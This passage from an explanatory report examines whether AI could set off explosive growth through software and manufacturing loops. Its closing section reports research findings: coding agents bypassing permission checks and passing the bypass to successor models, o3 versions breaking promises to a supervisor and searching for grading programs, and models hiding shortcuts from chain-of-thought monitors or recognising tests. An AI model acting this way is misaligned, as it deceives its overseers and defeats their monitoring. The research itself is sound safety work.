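If today's values of C and L are both 1, today's pace is also 1. The parameter ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, like bicycle frames and wheels, and a shortage of one limits the use of the other. If ρ = −0.2 and C stays at 1 while L grows without limit, L^(−0.2) shrinks to zero and F approaches (½)^(−5) = 2^5 = 32. With C fixed, even unlimited thinking would make research at most about 30 times faster.

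The limit depends heavily on ρ. At ρ = −0.4, which is close to estimates for labour and machinery in American manufacturing, research could never reach six times today's speed. The shortage also reduces the speed-up well before research reaches the limit. Forethought imagines a workforce that does 900 times as much thinking as today's. That would speed up research 30-fold if ρ were zero, as Forethought assumes, but only about 10-fold at −0.2 and 5-fold at −0.4.

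Once research effort (E) nears its limit, r no longer determines whether progress accelerates. E stops rising while ideas keep getting harder to find, so at r = 1.2 each doubling takes nearly 1.8 times as long as the last. With fixed chips, an explosion would therefore begin with a burst of rapid progress and then slow down.

People who expect an explosion reply that the last decade doesn't fit this picture. Computing power per researcher has grown enormously, so if computing power and researchers were strong complements, laboratories would have run short of researchers and found little use for more chips. Yet they still compete for both. Sceptics answer that the right measure is the number of experiments laboratories can run at close to the size of the best current models, rather than total computing power. They add that each of those experiments needs more computing power as models grow.

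Whitfill and Wu tested both views by estimating the elasticity of substitution with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This elasticity measures how far firms shift between thinking and compute when their relative prices change. The two are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. (The elasticity equals 1/(1 − ρ), so a ρ of −0.2 corresponds to 0.83.) Chips have become far cheaper relative to wages, and the laboratories now use far more compute per employee. Measured from these changes, the elasticity is 2.58, which makes thinking and compute good substitutes.

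When Whitfill and Wu allowed for the growing size of leading models, the result reversed. Near-frontier experiments had become more expensive relative to wages, but laboratories hadn't replaced them with extra staff. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improves, in which case human researchers could set one off without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible.

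The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year, and the authors estimated many of the wages from job advertisements and similar sources. They also had no figures for research computing, so they applied OpenAI's 2024 ratio of one to three to every firm and year. The number of frontier experiments therefore depends on that assumption, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

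The same dispute arises on a smaller scale in Forethought's table, where holding compute for experiments constant lowers r by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort, r should fall by about two-thirds, and the final median would be well below 1.

### Gains that appear only at scale

The Epoch AI newsletter essay raises a different difficulty, the size of the final training run. Its author's best guess is that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a paper the essay examines, suggests that much of the gain comes from a few old ideas that work better the more compute a developer uses, rather than from a steady flow of new algorithms, the usual explanation.

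The clearest case is the transformer, the design behind modern language models. In the paper's experiments, it was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design with 10^15 training calculations, and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 calculations, the scale of recent large models in the paper's data, gives a gain of more than 20,000 times. Most of that gain comes from two innovations, the transformer itself and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. With chips fixed, developers would stop getting this kind of gain, and estimates of r that credit it to researchers are too high.

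The extrapolation is bold because it extends the trend to about 100,000 times the compute used in the largest experiments. The essay also finds that better data has driven much of the recent progress, and AI might be able to produce better data without larger training runs. Many estimates of r also assume that software improves only threefold a year, and correcting that to tenfold would raise them. On balance, the author now considers an explosion less likely than before, but still gives a 100,000-fold software gain within a year about a 15% chance.

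### Limits to working in parallel

Limits on how much research can be done in parallel, as well as limited compute, could slow the software loop. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that the standard growth model has no upper limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Forethought's penalty makes extra researchers less productive, but in the model enough of them could still produce any amount of progress in an afternoon.

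Some steps in research must happen in sequence. In a training run, some calculations depend on earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't make any single run faster. Researchers also have to combine their findings and avoid repeating each other's work. Trammell calls the tools for this "parallelization technology" and gives Anthropic's teams of agents as an example. The tools available at any given time can put only a limited amount of effort to use.

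The outcome depends on how fast the tools improve. If they keep up with the number of AI researchers, the usual forecast holds. If they fall behind the researchers but still improve faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If they improve only fast enough to sustain steady growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

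Trammell doesn't expect these limits to prevent an explosion. Copies of a model start with the same knowledge and can share code and records immediately, so switching from human to machine researchers could bring a large one-time gain. But identical copies share the same blind spots, which makes a thousand of them less useful than a thousand different people. Trammell suggests giving progressively larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time to see when adding agents stops helping. A laboratory could run that test now, and the result would be better evidence of the loop's speed than another estimate of r from old data.

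These bottlenecks also affect which countries can run the loop. The more progress depends on experiments, the more the American lead in chips matters. If thinking can replace most experiments, a Chinese laboratory with good models and far fewer chips could still set off an acceleration.

### What the measurements show

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025 and are now as long as 27 hours. The longest horizons come from tasks with checkable answers. Models are still weaker where success depends on judgement, which is consistent with their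 failure to design a useful evaluation.

METR also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, scores rose only 1.4 times as fast as in the earlier period.

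Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, so the two accounts differ less than they seem to.

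In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own work, according to the news site Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, although the model Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment. Yet on 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

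These statements can all be true. A time horizon measures what a model can do, and a laboratory whose models can handle longer tasks doesn't necessarily do research faster. Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal view, argues that code output can rise a lot while research speeds up much less. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the work goes at most twice as fast, because the other half remains. METR's figure of 1.9 and Google's steady trend also describe different companies, each compared with its own past.

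Kavukcuoglu's statement is about the causes of progress, while the October report was about its speed. In the growth model, a steady pace requires more research effort every year because ideas become harder to find. At r = 1.2, each doubling of efficiency requires nearly 1.8 times as much effort to keep the growth rate the same. If AI now supplies most of that increase, it is a major factor in Google's gains even though the trend shows no acceleration. Google also released several Gemini 4 models in the weeks before the interview, so the pace may have changed since October. But more frequent releases don't prove faster progress, and the head of a laboratory has an interest in impressing customers and investors.

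None of these figures measures r, because people still do part of the research at every laboratory, but they are relevant to the compute objection. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling of speed from extra AI labour rules out the strongest versions of that objection, since some values of ρ that economists have estimated elsewhere would have capped the speed-up below twofold. The test is imperfect because Anthropic's computing power was not held constant. Davidson also considers later bottlenecks to have always been the most plausible kind, and a twofold speed-up is little evidence about a limit at tenfold or thirtyfold.

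## How the manufacturing loop works and how fast it could run

A developer can copy an improved model onto thousands of computers in hours, but every additional robot needs metal, motors, chips and factory time. The speed of the manufacturing loop depends on how fast robots learn, which matters for the learning claim, and on how fast automated factories can produce more machines and factories, which matters for the growth claim. The evidence on learning comes mostly from companies that can't get enough data, and the evidence on growth is mostly from models of a hypothetical future economy.

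### One turn of the learning cycle

At a training centre in Beijing's Shijingshan District, dozens of robots practise picking things up. For each grasp, a robot has to see the object, judge its distance and angle, and control the force of its fingers (Li, 2026, *Chinese robotics firms race to roll out components and data systems*). Cameras don't show directly how heavy an object is or when it starts to slip, so the robot also needs sensors for touch and force.

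The software then has to predict how a movement will change the robot's surroundings. Some developers train a world model to do this. MERICS's *Embodied AI* (2026) calls the world model a broad and ill-defined idea, though many practitioners consider it the way forward. Other robots use a vision-language-action model, a type Google DeepMind originated with RT-2. It uses a language model to interpret camera images and an instruction, then outputs movements directly.

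When the robot acts, its sensors record the result. If a cup slips, the recording links the slip to the images and the finger force, and a person may correct the grip. Engineers add these recordings to the training data and retrain the model. They then install the new version on every robot of that type, called a *fleet update*, so one robot's experience can change how thousands of others behave.

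The Chinese start-up Spirit AI plans to run this whole cycle in working factories. CnTechPost's *Spirit AI partners with Bosch to accelerate embodied AI deployment in China* (2026) reports that, under a two-year agreement, Spirit AI will collect data in Bosch's Chinese factories and logistics centres, train its models on the data and deploy them there. The announcement doesn't show how much each cycle improves the robots.

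### What training centres collect

Few robots have jobs varied enough to supply this data, so Chinese provinces and cities fund robot boot camps. Around 100 employees at one camp in Hubei teach robots to iron shirts and wipe tables, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In teleoperation, a person steers the robot remotely while it records its camera images and joint movements, while motion capture software converts a person's movements into training data.

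Motion capture records how a hand moves but not what a robot's fingers would feel. Xinhua's *中 체화지능, '몸체' 경쟁에서 '두뇌' 경쟁으로 전환 가속...상용화 과제는?* (2026) explains that data on touch, force and slipping has to come from real robots, whereas developers of language models could train on text from the internet. Some companies try to save money with simulation. MERICS reports that Galbot generates artificial examples of hands gripping objects, and that Unitree trains its robots in complex movements using Nvidia's simulation software. Robots trained in a simulator can learn only the physics its programmers put in, so real recordings remain valuable. A start-up profiled by the Fujian provincial government (2026) says that high-quality data is already priced by the hour.

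Most Chinese embodied models have trained on fewer than 100,000 hours of data, according to a research institute cited by Xinhua. A person takes about 17 years to spend that many hours awake, but a thousand robots working 20 hours a day could record them in five days. The company Galaxy General says it has already deployed more than a thousand robots in factories (Chi, 2026, *China's embodied intelligence is moving from stage to factory floor*).

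The greater shortage is of varied data. In KrASIA's *Robotics will not get its "GPT moment" by following LLMs*, the chief scientist of the robot maker Agibot says the field lacks recordings that cover many settings, tasks and robot bodies and that include failures and corrections. A robot that lifts the same crate ten thousand times probably adds little useful data after the first few hundred lifts. Companies also find it hard to share data because their hardware and software differ. Clumsy robots get repetitive jobs, which produce data that does little to improve them, so the cycle is slow to start.

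It is also unclear how much data would be enough. Developers of language models can use scaling laws to predict how much a model will improve as its size and training data grow. Robot developers are still looking for an equivalent, Xinhua reports. *Embodied AI Lags LLMs by at Least Five Years, Experts Say* (Yicai Global, 2026) reports that estimate from speakers at the 2026 World Robot Conference. One speaker, Zhang Jianzhong, runs the chip maker Moore Threads, which would benefit if robot models became larger.

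### Whether robot experience improves general models

The learning claim requires robot experience to make AI better at tasks other than the ones the robot practised, such as designing a bridge or working out from a description why an engine has failed. There is little evidence that this happens. A robot that gets better at folding towels by folding towels doesn't test the claim, because it is improving at the task it practised.

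Accounts from the industry mostly describe knowledge moving in the opposite direction, from general models into robots. Agibot's chief scientist says that developers made many "embodied foundation models" by refining existing open-source models with teleoperation recordings, rather than by training mainly on robot data. Such a robot's skill may come as much from the text and images used to train the original model as from the robot's own experience. Measuring how much each contributes would require comparing models trained with and without robot data.

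Damon Binder, a researcher at the American funder Coefficient Giving, expects general intelligence to come before useful robots. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that AI able to do every remote job, including animation and mechanical engineering, would already have the spatial reasoning and real-time control needed to operate machinery. Binder adds that hardware isn't the obstacle, because machines can do skilled work when someone competent controls them. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate through robots.

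These examples support the point about hardware better than the point about intelligence, because the people at the controls had a lifetime of physical experience. An AI trained in a data centre might need far less physical experience than today's robots, or none, but the examples are not evidence of that. If Binder is right, capable robots will be a by-product of the software loop, but if the Chinese scientists who favour embodiment are right, robots will have to learn in factories and homes before AI becomes general.

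### Three stages of industrial growth

The growth claim depends on AI being able to direct physical work, however it learned to do so. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), published by Forethought as a rough research note, describes how growth might then unfold.

The loop would begin with AI directing human workers. Workers would carry phones or other sensors, and AI would watch what they do, advise each of them and reorganise the factory around them. Davidson and Hadshar guess that better individual work would double output, better organisation would triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again, for a total increase of about tenfold. This stage needs no new robots, so it could start early, but the gain would come only once because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

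Fully autonomous factories would follow. They would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, until the network as a whole could reproduce without any single robot having to copy itself. The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things, on the principle that smaller objects are quicker to make. Davidson and Hadshar base their estimate of its top speed on biology, where fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. These growth rates are weak evidence about what engineers could build, because they come from living things.

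Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time for autonomous factories in two ways. The first divides the value of physical capital by the value it produces in a year. American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of capital, which gives a doubling time of about two years. (Forethought's page prints both figures in billions, but they must be trillions. Binder, also using Bureau of Economic Analysis data, puts private capital across the whole economy at about $27 trillion.) Factories that run day and night under skilled AI management would be more productive, so Davidson and Hadshar shorten the estimate to a year or less.

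The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours at twice the average pace would produce $240,000 of work a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. That price assumes the factories already exist. Building new ones fast enough to double the number of robots raises the estimate to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour in robot production lowers it to about one year.

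Both methods produce an estimate of one year only after adjustments of twofold or more, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. American manufacturers also make food and medicines, which can't be used as equipment. Elsewhere in the note, Davidson and Hadshar expect the first doublings to take "a few years".

Later doublings would be faster if robots became cheaper to build. In many industries, costs fall by half after production has doubled a certain number of times. Davidson and Hadshar have no trustworthy data for robots, but they estimate from other industries that the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings and the first doubling took a year, ten doublings would take about five and a half years. The software loop would complete ten doublings in roughly two years under Forethought's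 median estimate of r.

### The input-output model

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of essays by Binder, replaces these rough calculations with a model of the whole economy. The model uses input-output tables, in which government statisticians record what every industry buys from every other. The basic idea is easiest to see in an economy that makes only one good, a general-purpose machine.

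Suppose that for every dollar of machines produced, 50 cents' worth goes into making them and 10 cents' worth replaces machines that have worn out. Producing a dollar's worth a year also requires a dollar's worth of machines already in place. That leaves 40 cents to add to each dollar of existing machines, so the economy can grow at a rate g of 0.4 a year:

1 = 0.5 + 0.1 + g × 1

With continuous compounding, the doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 (0.69) divided by g, or 1.7 years. It depends heavily on how many hours a day factories run. If the same machines run twice as many hours without wearing out any sooner, each dollar of output needs only 50 cents' worth of machines and 5 cents of replacement, so g rises to 0.9 and the doubling time falls to about nine months.

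The full model has 398 industries, and the equation becomes

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the yearly output of every industry. The input matrix A gives the dollars of each good that an industry uses up for every dollar of its own output, such as the steel in a car. The capital matrix B gives the value of each good that must already be installed, such as the presses in the car factory. The depreciation matrix D gives the amount of each good needed every year to replace worn-out capital. The equation divides all output among inputs, replacements and growth, leaving nothing for households or exports.

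Only one growth rate, g, allows every industry to have positive output and grow at the same pace. Economists call it the von Neumann growth rate, and it is the fastest growth the economy can sustain. Binder calculates it from 2017 American data, assuming that AI can do all human work but that no other technology improves.

The rates below are for "emergency utilisation", in which plants run around the clock as in wartime, with realistic pauses for maintenance. Each row includes the costs in the rows above it.

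| Cost added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Construction delays | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Consumption | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

Robots and computing have little effect on the growth rate because Binder assumes they are cheap. A robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four people, and a $425,000 share of a data centre does the thinking for about 130. In the fastest-growing economy, robot manufacturing accounts for only 1.4% of output, while machinery's share rises from 1.1% to 17%. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46.

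Oil is a bigger problem than metals, because growing the economy fourfold would use up most of the remaining oil reserves. The table allows for more expensive energy, but switching completely from fossil fuels would slow growth further. Before accounting for delays and consumption, Binder estimates a growth rate of 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. Binder agreed with a reader who objected that four hours is far too little.

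Delays matter because equipment in an unfinished factory produces nothing while the rest of the economy grows. Binder assumes an average wait of six months for buildings and one month for other goods. Materials arrive throughout construction, so a six-month average wait corresponds to about a year of building. If the average wait for buildings alone were two years, the rate would drop from 0.79 to 0.49, before counting the extra cost of mining and energy.

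Consumption, the last row, depends on politics as much as economics. The figure there implies that a little over half of the surplus is reinvested. A government preparing for war might reinvest more, and one whose voters wanted better houses might reinvest less.

### Getting there from today's economy

These rates describe an economy that already consists mainly of industries that build other industries. The American economy produces many consumer goods and services but few machine tools. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates how long it would take to shift from the current economy to the one these rates assume.

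In a simple model, investors put part of each year's national income into a separate, fully automated economy that reinvests everything it makes. If they put in 13% a year, total output doubles in about five years. Even at 0.1%, it doubles in about twelve, because compounding soon matters more than the size of the original investment.

The detailed version tracks 71 industries and keeps household consumption at today's level. Machinery and metal production double within months because they start small. Electricity grows much more slowly because it is already a large industry and power stations need a lot of capital. With construction delays, it takes about four years to double and roughly two more to double again. Binder treats energy as the best single measure of the economy's physical size, so even on these optimistic assumptions, the first few years would look more like an investment boom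 than an explosion.

In the third part, Binder lets production methods change but still adds no new inventions. Factories without people need no offices or payroll departments. Equipment can be flimsier, because in an economy that doubles every year, a machine's output thirty years from now hardly matters. Older methods also become attractive when robots supply cheap labour. A 1947 steel mill, for example, used more workers and less machinery than a modern one. Binder's central estimate of the growth rate rises to between one and two a year, for doubling times of four to eight months before consumption. This estimate is less certain than the earlier ones because it depends on how far factories can economise on equipment and how comparable old and new production data are.

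The results are similar across rich countries. With free labour and factories running their current hours, a coarser version of the model gives 0.54 for the United States, 0.50 for Japan and 0.39 for Germany. The model gives no figure for China, the country most people associate with the manufacturing path. In a comment on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder reports finding no reliable Chinese data but expects a somewhat higher rate, because Chinese industry uses more labour and less capital.

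### Objections to the model

The most important assumption is that AI can already do the cognitive work people do, at a competitive cost, and can control robots well enough to replace manual workers. Binder acknowledges this, and describes economists' forecasts of slow growth as implicit predictions that full automation won't happen. The equation can't show whether it will. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, similarly objects that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but does little to establish how likely it is. The criticism seems fair, but showing that it is possible is still useful, because anyone who expects full automation but ordinary growth then has to explain what would hold growth back.

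One possible limit on growth is a small set of tasks that machines can't do. Binder replies that if people still had to handle one task in twenty, the workers released from the other nineteen could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This argument works for tasks that most people can learn quickly, but less well if the remaining task is repairing a machine that only a few hundred engineers understand.

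Chips may be a more serious obstacle. The model uses input-output tables measured in dollars and treats all spending within an industry as interchangeable. A reader of the series suggested that production of the most advanced chips could be the main bottleneck, because it is extremely complex and takes years to expand. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, but conceded that there could be a bottleneck within a larger industry that the data don't show. Governments have struggled to reproduce TSMC's factories outside Taiwan, which supports the reader's view, at least for the first few doublings. Robots that could run on older chips would ease the problem.

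Another reader asked who would buy all the output. In the model, most of it is machinery and buildings for further growth, so households don't need to buy it, but someone still has to want the expansion. That could be companies hoping for later profits or governments seeking military strength. Binder also argues that stopping the expansion would require almost every country to agree, since an automated economy could grow almost anywhere.

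### Robots today

The number of robots is growing far more slowly than these models envisage. The International Federation of Robotics counted five million industrial robots in the world's factories in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. At that rate, the stock takes eight years to double. China had 2.027 million robots at the end of 2024, according to China Daily (2025). Installations in 2025 added at most 17% to that stock, and at that rate it would take more than four years to double. Xinhua reports that the federation expects the Chinese market to grow by only 5 to 10% a year through 2029.

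These figures show that the loop has barely started. They don't contradict Binder, whose model begins once AI can replace human labour. If robots began to build robots on a large scale, the doubling time of the robot stock should fall towards two years, and statisticians could detect the change.

Production of humanoid robots is growing faster, but from a small base. China produced 12,800 of them in 2025, about 90% of the world total, compared with 556,000 industrial robots in a year. UBTECH's plant in Liuzhou alone now has nearly enough capacity to match that humanoid output. Xinhua cautions that a shipped robot has not necessarily been put to work. MERICS lists training centres and research laboratories among the main users, so part of the output is used to train later robots.

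MERICS reports that Chinese humanoid robots struggle with fine manipulation, such as fitting cables or inserting small parts, and that many impressive videos show robots following a programme or a remote operator. UBTECH's founder has said humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans". Chi, writing in Chinese state media, describes a better result in Nanchang, where project managers say their eight Agibot machines inspect tablet computers at 80 to 90% of human efficiency, though a fixed inspection line is among the easier places for a robot to do well.

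Humanoid robots are also expensive compared with Chinese workers. A Chinese industrial humanoid costs 300,000 to 500,000 yuan, while a factory worker costs about 80,000 a year. A robot that costs 400,000 yuan and works three shifts at half a person's efficiency replaces one and a half workers, so it would take more than three years to pay for itself, before electricity and repairs. Binder's assumptions give a payback time of six weeks. Lower Chinese wages account for roughly a factor of five of that difference, and the robot's price, working hours and efficiency account for the rest. The same robot would pay for itself much sooner in an American factory, so China's advantage in making robots does not necessarily make it the best place to use them.

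Investors have turned to robot software. Chinese embodied AI companies raised 93.5 billion yuan ($14.1 billion) in the first half of 2026, five times as much as a year earlier, according to The Business Times' *China's robot makers have mastered the moves* (2026). A co-founder of Spirit AI told the newspaper that the "brain" is the weakest part of the robot. American companies lead in some advanced robot AI, and Chinese developers hope that factories full of training data will help them catch up. Chen's *China's robot firms' lament* (2026) also reports that Chinese firms lack enough data and a good brain. *Physical AI*, from Georgetown University's CSET, finds that the mature software, hardware and data that robots need to move through changing surroundings do not yet exist at scale anywhere.

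China also can't yet build all the parts itself. MERICS finds that 63% of the key companies in the supply chain for humanoid robot components are Chinese, but German and Japanese companies provide 90% of the special ball screws that position a robot's joints precisely. Most major Chinese robot developers use Nvidia products, such as its simulation software and its Jetson modules, which put an AI chip inside the robot. If automated Chinese factories had to import these modules, they could multiply only as fast as foreign suppliers and the American government allowed. Export controls have so far focused on data-centre chips, but MERICS warns that this may change as the chips inside robots become more powerful.

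## How safety fails when AI improves its own software

Software self-improvement doesn't depend on imported ball screws or robot chips, and its failures may not be visible to a neighbour or a factory inspector. The faults arise in a model's training or in the work of agents that help build the next model, and at first they usually stay on the developer's computers. Researchers have demonstrated many of these faults individually, but there is much less evidence on how they combine over many rounds of self-improvement, so that part of the account relies on inference.

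### Flaws that pass from one model to the next

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes two coding agents that find the same way to bypass a permission check. One uses it once and keeps no record. The other saves it as a reusable skill, gets a high score for the task and uses the skill again. If the developer later trains a new model on records of the second agent's work, the new model may learn the bypass too.

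The survey takes its terms from evolution. *Selection* is the evaluator's choice of which changes to keep. *Inheritance* is whatever carries a chosen change forward, such as model weights, training data, saved notes or tools. A flaw can survive selection because it raises the score or tends to accompany something else that does.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies flaws of the second sort with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes the average level of a trait. In its simplest form:

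change in average trait = covariance of trait and reward ÷ average reward

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at a task and bypasses a permission check in 20 of them. Attempts with the bypass succeed 80% of the time and the others 40%, and the developer trains the next model to imitate only the successes. There are 16 successes with the bypass and 32 without it, so the bypass rises from 20% of attempts to a third of the training examples. If each new model uses the bypass as often as its examples did, that share reaches half in the next round and two-thirds in the one after, even though nobody intended to reward the bypass.

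The paper first tested the equation on a simple learner, a table of probabilities for each action. The reward depended on the quality of the action, not on the trait. The trait still spread when it was positively correlated with quality, and declined when the correlation was negative. This demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show how strong it is in a leading model.

Reading the training data won't always reveal an inherited flaw. Gong and colleagues cite experiments in which one model passed a trait to another through generated data that didn't visibly contain it, and others in which hidden behaviour survived safety training. Deleting the original skill may not help, because its effects can already have passed to later models. The evaluator can also get worse. If a laboratory updates an automated judge using outputs that the judge approved earlier, the judge's blind spots may grow with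 each round. Chen and colleagues think the safety stakes are highest in systems that rewrite their own evaluators without human review.

The first visible sign of an inherited flaw may be a rise in scores, which looks like success. To notice the problem, a developer would have to test safety separately from ability after each change and record where each change came from. The evidence so far comes mostly from separate experiments, which Gong and colleagues acknowledge don't establish a drift across many updates. Even if several successors share a fault, it may have a common cause rather than having passed from one to another.

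### Training that rewards pleasing the grader

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader is usually a program or another model, and it can make mistakes. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes two problems that people often confuse. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend, as when an agent in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting targets. *Reward-seeking* means working out what will score well and acting on that. A model that could fake a test result, but refrains because the grader would probably catch it, is reward-seeking without reward hacking, and it loses that reason to behave well when there is no grader.

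Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that follows its developer's intentions and one that follows the grader act the same whenever the developer and grader agree. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, wrote thousands of fictional memos, articles and papers about what the grader prefers and what users or OpenAI's leaders prefer. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. A second copy learned the reverse. Neither style is better, so if the first copy uses double quotation marks more than the second does, the model is following the grader.

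They made the two preferences conflict because an earlier version of the test had failed. When the documents gave only one party's preference, models tended to assume that everyone else shared it. The researchers also kept the preferences out of the prompt, because a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test. To check the method, they trained three models to please a known party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders), and the method identified the right party each time.

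They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions followed the grader more. Their preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little.

A more worrying test concerned honesty. The model could finish its task only by breaking an explicit promise it had made to a supervisor.

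| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In the late version, the odds of a broken promise were nearly 70 times as high under one belief as under the other, compared with about twice as high in the early version. The late version was therefore quite honest when it expected honesty to score well, so an ordinary honesty test could have given it a good result. In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b, a model with publicly available weights, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

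These figures describe unfinished models on a narrow range of tasks, not the o3 that OpenAI released. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. This doesn't refute the o3 result, because the two models differ in many ways, probably including how much reinforcement learning they received. But it suggests that this kind of training doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

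Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research offer a partial explanation of when reward-seeking appears. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a given amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. Suppose a developer has enough computing power for 10,000 training attempts. If these are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind has 1,000 chances to be useful, but over a thousand kinds it has only ten. The habit of guessing what the grader will reward can help in all 10,000 attempts either way. *Physics of RL*, which uses a toy model, similarly hypothesises that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant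 even if it is very rare at the start.

If that is right, training on a wider range of cases, the usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong lesson, could make this fault worse. The software loop would add to this risk if AI agents produced many new training tasks for their successors. An early visible sign is a model that writes about its grader or searches for it. In some of Højmark and colleagues' tests, o3 versions searched for or read the grading program in up to a third of samples.

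### Warning signs that disappear

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. Developers use other models to scan this text, called the chain of thought, for cheating. The method works only as long as the text reflects what the model is doing, and training could make the text inaccurate.

Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut. The model can avoid the penalty by giving up shortcuts or by no longer writing about them, and the second option lets it keep any reward the shortcuts bring. If it took 40 shortcuts in every 100 tasks both before and after the penalty was introduced, but mentioned 30 of them before and only five after, a monitor that read only the reasoning would wrongly report a sharp fall in cheating.

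Reasoning can be incomplete even without such a penalty. In one set of tests, Højmark and colleagues found o3 versions writing about the grader in 30 to 32% of transcripts but taking actions aimed at it in 39 to 42%, so some of those actions came without any stated reason. They also cite Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor read the model's internal activity instead of its words. The monitor detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders grew during training. Monitors of this kind could partly replace the chain of thought if it became unreliable.

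Alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, can lose their value in the same way. According to OpenAI, models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results. A good result is weaker evidence if the model may have recognised the test.

This failure has no dependable first sign, because the evidence that would reveal it disappears. A developer might notice that reported cheating has fallen sharply while scores have stayed high.

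### Danger before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that relying on pre-release testing is inadequate for AI. Companies usually test products such as cars and children's toys before selling them because the main danger is to the customer. But an AI developer may give a new model access to its code, computers and next training run months before any customer sees the model.

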